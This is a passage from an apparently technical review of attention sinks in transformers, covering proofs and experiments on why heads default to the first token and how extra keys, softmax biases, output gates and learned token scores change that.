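| Splitting vectors into position and content | The calculation keeps the global average and b_Q | Preference is lost or counts as matching |
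| Calculating preferences from b_Q | The rest of the queries has no shared part | Preference due to shared content counts as matching |
| Separating position and token factors | One query token can stand for the others | Matching by that token counts as preference |
| Centring queries and keys of one type | Only differences within the type matter | A preference for the whole type disappears |
| Contrasting matching and non-matching keys | Both groups of keys have the same average | Preference counts as matching |
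| Shifting token vectors | W_Q has a numerically reliable pseudoinverse | The preference due to b_Q is inaccurate |

Differences between estimates of a head's preference can be informative. In a head without RoPE, for example, subtracting the preference computed from the query bias b_Q from the preference computed from the mean query leaves the part due to content that the queries share.

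## Why heads keep a default, and what happens when it gets its own parameters

In most of the models discussed so far, the strongest standing preference is for a token that contributes almost nothing to the output. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models lacking some part of GPT-2's circuit still develop attention sinks, so the sink probably serves a purpose that does not depend on that circuit. Researchers have proposed that it lets a head do nothing, and that it slows the blending of information between tokens. If either proposal is right, sinks should shrink in models that can get the same effect in another way. Several changes to the architecture test this prediction.

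### Doing nothing with weights that add up to one

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy can keep its output small by giving nearly all its weight to a token with a short value vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's plotted example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

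Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, link this behaviour to extremely large activations, known as outliers. A softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, so a head can bring its output close to zero only by widening the gap between the default token's score and the others. With 1,000 other tokens, the gap must be about 11.5 to leave them 1 per cent of the weight in total, and about 13.8 to leave them 0.1 per cent. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which causes outliers elsewhere in the network. The paper tests a clipped softmax, which can output exact zeros, and a gate on the head's output. With these changes, BERT, the language model OPT and image models all developed much smaller outliers and performed as well as before or slightly better.

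The default can be a token other than the first. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed there instead. A token that never varies carries no information about the text, and a head can easily learn to recognise it.

### A task that cannot do without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax head must form a sink to solve at least one kind of task. Each input has an opening token, a trigger at a random later position and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark which kind of token it is. The other coordinates hold random content, except in the opening token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the opening token. Everywhere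 else it must output zero.

The theorem for a single layer with one head guarantees an error level η for any small numbers ε and δ. If the model's worst error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ the opening token gets a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position. The theorem requires texts of at least four tokens, vectors with at least five coordinates, and independent random content with a bounded probability density. The value of η depends on all of these.

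The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that ordinary tokens keep a fixed share of the attention weight at non-trigger positions, however small the error becomes. Since the output there must be almost zero, the OV part has to map many ordinary tokens to almost nothing. Two of those tokens differ substantially in just one content coordinate. If each in turn is placed between the opening token and a trigger, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But because the OV part maps both tokens to almost nothing, the head's two outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value vector they contain, and that one vector cannot supply the required difference for every coordinate.

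A head can meet these requirements without a query bias. Every ordinary token has a one in the same coordinate, and a single large entry in W_QK can link that coordinate to the opening token's marker. The opening token then scores highly for every ordinary query, as it would with a suitable b_Q. The trigger has a zero in that coordinate, so other entries of W_QK can make the trigger attend evenly to everything except the opening token. The head's standing preference therefore holds only for ordinary queries.

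The theorem depends on softmax. Ran-Milo also considers a head with weights

a_ij = ReLU(s_ij) / (i − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. (For the first token, the divisor is 1.) These weights can all be zero at once, and one such head solves the task exactly without ever attending to the opening token at non-trigger positions. Models trained on 16-token inputs behaved as the theory predicts. The softmax version put almost all its weight on the opening token when there was nothing to report, while the ReLU version solved the task about as well without a sink.

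The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers. If the trigger comes third or later, at least one layer must have a near-total sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head gave the opening token almost no weight, while others had clear sinks.

It is unclear how many heads in language models perform a task this strict. Ran-Milo cites the apostrophe head and a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose. Both heads do something similar to the trigger task, but neither has to output exactly zero, and later layers may tolerate small errors. A real head also reads only some of the directions in the residual stream, so its OV part may map many ordinary words to short vectors, and any of those words could serve as its default.

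### Limiting how far information spreads

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that sinks matter for the model as a whole. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens. Over many layers and long texts, this averaging can make the vectors too similar to be useful, which the paper calls over-mixing.

To measure mixing, the paper asks how much the final vector of token j changes if the initial vector of token i changes slightly. It proves an upper bound of the form

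C^L Σ_paths ā^(L) ā^(L−1) … ā^(1)

Here L is the number of layers, and C limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Each path goes from token i to token j, taking one step per layer. The factor ā for a step is the sum of all the heads' attention weights between the two tokens, plus a small term if the step stays at the same token.

In a GPT-type model, the first token attends only to itself, so a change to a later token cannot pass through it. The more attention heads give to the first token, the less weight remains for spreading that change between other tokens. If every head gives the first token 60 per cent of its attention, a step between two other tokens carries at most 40 per cent of each head's weight, and two such steps in sequence carry at most 16 per cent. These limits assume that the attention weights are fixed, although changing a token would also alter them.

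The paper tests this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the other tokens' vectors move. Without the start token, the vectors move much more and attention is spread more evenly. This is consistent with the argument, but it is weak evidence that the sink's purpose is to limit sensitivity, because removing a token the model relies on may disrupt the model in many ways.

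If the argument is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The paper reports support for both predictions, and finds strong sinks in about 80 per cent of the heads of Llama 3.1-405B. But Park and colleagues found the same share in the 8-billion-parameter version, using different texts, and Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families. The prediction about length has better support. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, models that could attend only to a small window of recent tokens developed no sink.

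The two proposals are compatible, since a head that copies nothing also mixes nothing. To tell them apart, we need a default that does one without the other.

### Training on every position or only on the answer

If sinks let heads do nothing, they should be weaker in a model that pays no price for unwanted output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tests this by changing only the training objective. Its models have about a million parameters and eight layers. Each text contains 96 symbols, with four key–value pairs hidden among filler, and the model must give the value that belongs to one of the keys. One version trained on predicting every symbol as well as the answer, and the other trained on the answer alone. The figures are averages over three runs of each:

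| Training objective | Mean weight on the first token | Same, in the layer with the most | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 31.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |
| Answer only | 4.9% | 6.7% | 33.3% |

If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get about 1 per cent of it. The result fits Ran-Milo's theorem, in which the sink is necessary because the model must output zero at every position but one. When the training loss excludes the output at most positions, a head can copy irrelevant content to those positions with little effect on the loss.

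The first token's share of attention also depended on the filler, which repeats a pattern of 24 symbols with random symbols in some places. In single trial runs, the first token received 43.8 per cent of the attention when half of the filler was random and 9.5 per cent when only 15 per cent was. A head benefits less from looking back at random symbols, so a default is more useful to it.

But the answer-only version also got feedback on one symbol per text instead of nearly all of them, so part of the gap may come from weaker training. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after a model has trained effectively, and neither version learned the task well, since picking one of the four values in the text at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The runs that predicted every position are also the three that differed so widely earlier, and the lowest of them was less than twice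 the answer-only average. A stronger test would train the answer-only version until it solved the task and then measure the sink again.

### Giving each head an extra key

Changes to the architecture allow more direct tests. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-type models with about 60 million parameters (not counting the embeddings) on 5 billion tokens, and gave each head an additional learned key k* that belongs to no token:

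a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / (exp(q_i · k* / √d) + Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d))

The extra key, k*, is called a key bias, but it is different from b_K, which is added to the key of every token. k* competes with the tokens for attention weight, and whatever weight it gets multiplies a value vector v*. This vector is learned in one version and set to zero in another, where the head copies nothing from it.

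| Change | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first ordinary token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token at the start of every text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Extra key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Extra key with zero value | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned vector added to the output, no extra key | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

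The sink moved entirely to the extra key, and predictions were as good as before. About four times as many heads had a sink as in the standard model, which suggests that many heads have a use for a default but that the small standard model had not learned to provide one. The last row rules out the explanation that heads used the first token mainly to add a constant vector to their output, because supplying that vector directly made almost no difference to the sink.

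Gu and colleagues then fixed v* at various lengths, which helps to separate the two proposals. With v* pointing along one coordinate, the share of heads with a sink on the extra key was 70 per cent at length 1, 44 per cent at length 5 and 1.5 per cent at length 20. At that last length, 26 per cent of heads again had a sink on the first token. A constant vector carries no information from one token to another, so attending to a long v* would still limit mixing, but it would not keep the head's output small. The return of the first-token sink is therefore easier to explain if heads need a default that has little effect on their output.

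Sun and colleagues (2024) had earlier added a key and a value to each head of GPT-2. The model performed as well as the standard one but had no massive activations, and its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer. A version with a learned token at the start of the text kept its massive activations, and Gu and colleagues found the same difference in their models. The learned token's distinctive key in every head still has to be computed from the residual stream, whereas k* gives each head that key directly. This supports the view that massive activations serve to produce a constant key.

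Gu and colleagues tested the sum-to-one rule directly by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. When they still divided by the total so that the weights added up to one, 30 per cent of heads had a sink. Without the division, only 0.4 per cent did, and the prediction error was slightly lower (3.70 against 3.74). To count sinks in the undivided version, they had to rescale the weights afterwards. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45 per cent with softmax to 2.5 per cent with the undivided sigmoid, although the prediction error rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The two sigmoid versions differ only in the division, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks.

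### One number per head in GPT-OSS

The extra key can be simplified further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in these models has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. If β is that number, the weights are

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(β) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

Unlike with k*, the default's score here doesn't depend on the query, so β is a standing preference for attending to nothing. It adds one parameter per head, or 1,536 in the smaller model, which has 24 layers of 64 heads.

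With the extra term, adding the same amount to every token's score changes the weights, because β stays fixed. If β is 4 and 50 tokens each score 0, the tokens get 48 per cent of the weight between them. Raising all their scores by 3 increases their share to 95 per cent. Parts of the score that depend only on the query, such as (W_Q x_i) · b_K in a head without RoPE, therefore no longer cancel, and they can control how much a head attends to the text as a whole. GPT-OSS has key biases, so its heads may use them this way, although RoPE also makes their effect vary with distance.

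A fixed β also loses influence as texts get longer. With 5,000 tokens at a score of 0, the default in this example would get only 1 per cent of the weight. To output almost nothing in a long text, a head needs a larger β or lower token scores.

Every second layer of GPT-OSS attends only to a window of 128 tokens, which makes a built-in default more useful. Once a text is longer than the window, those layers can no longer attend to its first token. Gu and colleagues found that the oldest token in such a window typically doesn't become a sink instead.

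OpenAI does not report a comparison with and without β. Park and colleagues measured almost no first-token sink in the smaller model, as we would expect if β had replaced the sink, but they had no otherwise identical model without β to compare it with.

### Gating a head's output

A gate lets a head stay silent without changing the softmax at all. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's averaged value vector by numbers between 0 and 1:

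o_i = σ(W_g x_i) ⊙ Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here σ is the sigmoid and W_g is a learned matrix. The gate depends on the query token's vector x_i, so the same head can be active at one position and silent at the next, wherever its attention goes. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, which they trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on the first token | Largest activation (mean over layers) | Perplexity |
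|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the output, one number per coordinate | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the output, one number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On each token's value vector | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

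The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the query token, and the gate can fall close to zero. A gate that never falls below 0.5 cannot turn off a head's output, and it leaves the sink almost as strong as before. A gate on the value vectors can make a token add almost nothing to the output, but it does so for every query, so the head still needs a sink when it should output nothing for a particular query.

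The gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left nearly two thirds of the sink. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations, which agrees with the experiments on normalisation in Llama-style models.

Gated models predict better mostly for reasons other than removing the sink. The gate that cannot close lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.90 but barely affected the sink, and the shared gate reached 5.80 with most of the sink still in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, without which W_V and W_O act together as a single linear map.

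The gate did help with texts longer than those in training. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of a gated and an ungated model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting RoPE, without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a benchmark of long-text tasks and the ungated model scored 31.7. Before the extension, they had scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model depends on its sink, which adapts poorly to the change to RoPE, but they have not tested this explanation separately.

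#### Why gating failed in small models

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also added a gate to its million-parameter models. The first token received 26.1 per cent of the attention with the gate and 31.6 per cent without it, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The paper calls the result inconclusive and explains, convincingly, that the gates were still mostly open after only 1,500 training steps. Their average value was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

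This resembles the gate that could not fall below 0.5, which had an average value of 0.65 and also left the sink in place. The small models therefore don't contradict the published effect. They show that adding a gate removes the sink only if the model also learns to close it.

Qiu and colleagues give only one figure for each version in the large experiment, which could be misleading given how much repeated runs of the same small model can differ. But larger models may vary less, and chance is unlikely to produce results that depend so consistently on whether and when the gate can close.

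#### Which models use these changes

Like GPT-OSS, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models have a built-in default, provided by gates. Park and colleagues found almost no first-token sink in them either.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 combines gated attention with linear attention, which stores a fixed-size summary of the text and has no softmax weights to distribute. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use gated attention. K3's technical report includes benchmark scores but no measurements of attention to the first token, so whether K3 has a sink is still unknown.

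A gate also makes attention weights harder to interpret. When the gate is closed, a head's weights have no effect on the output, so they may fall on any token. A preference in those weights could then be an accident of training, so researchers looking for standing preferences in a gated model should weight each query by how far its gate is open.

### A learned score for every token

The extra key, the number in the softmax and the gate all give a head a way to attend to nothing in particular. They don't help it to rank the tokens in the text. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, add parameters for that purpose to image models, whose tokens are small square patches of a picture. Each head gets a learned vector w, and the score becomes

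s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + w · x_j

The second term is a standing preference by definition, because it does not depend on the query. It has the same form as the query-bias term, which is the dot product of x_j with g = W_Kᵀ b_Q. Unlike g, which must lie in the row space of W_K, w can point in any direction.

Herr and colleagues added this term to trained models and continued training. They then compared each token's learned score, w · x_j, with the column average of the original part of the score, q_i · k_j averaged over all queries. Over 200 images, the correlation rose from about 0.5 in the early layers to about 0.98 in the last ones, although the training did not reward this match.

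Herr and colleagues describe the new term as capturing the query-independent part of attention and the query–key term as capturing what is specific to each query. But the correlation shows that both terms favour the same tokens, so the division seems less clean. If w had taken over the whole preference, the column averages of the query–key term would have become nearly equal, leaving little to correlate with. The models had already learned these preferences in their queries and keys before w existed, so the new term probably adds to them. The learned score therefore predicts which tokens a head favours but underestimates how strongly.

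#### Discarding tokens before computing their keys

A model can compute w · x_j before it computes any keys or values, so it can skip them for tokens with low scores. Herr and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 90 per cent of tokens in the first layer and gradually reduced the share to 10 per cent in the last. Each head made its own selection, and every token kept its query. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and timed the models on a single image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

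| Model | Original accuracy | With learned scores, all tokens | With learned scores, pruned | Time per image, original and pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.13% | 72.66% | 69.10% | 48 and 33 ms |
| DeiT-S | 79.83% | 80.19% | 78.55% | 92 and 63 ms |
| DeiT-B | 81.80% | 81.79% | 80.59% | 195 and 140 ms |
| ViT-L | 85.95% | 85.85% | 84.66% | 557 and 407 ms |

Pruning lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points in the three larger models and about 3 points in the smallest, and made all four 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. In an object detector built on DeiT-S, it lowered the main accuracy score from 43.3 to 42.7. The small gains without pruning may come from the additional training, which the original models did not receive.

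The models had to adapt to the missing tokens. When Herr and colleagues trained DeiT-S without pruning and pruned it only afterwards, accuracy fell to 76.90 per cent. The 78.55 per cent in the table therefore measures how well a model can learn to work with a selection that ignores the query. The lower figure better indicates how far the unpruned model's attention already followed such a selection.

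Herr and colleagues selected tokens for a pretrained DeiT-S in two ways, once for all queries together and once for each query separately. The gap between the two selections shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layers, where different queries mostly attend to the same few tokens.

Those tokens could be informative parts of the image, but some could be sinks. Image models can develop sinks on plain background patches, and a sink would receive a high learned score and survive pruning. Language models need to keep the sink when they discard other tokens, so good accuracy after pruning doesn't show that the remaining tokens carry useful content. Measuring the lengths of their value vectors would help distinguish the two cases, as it did for the separators in BERT.
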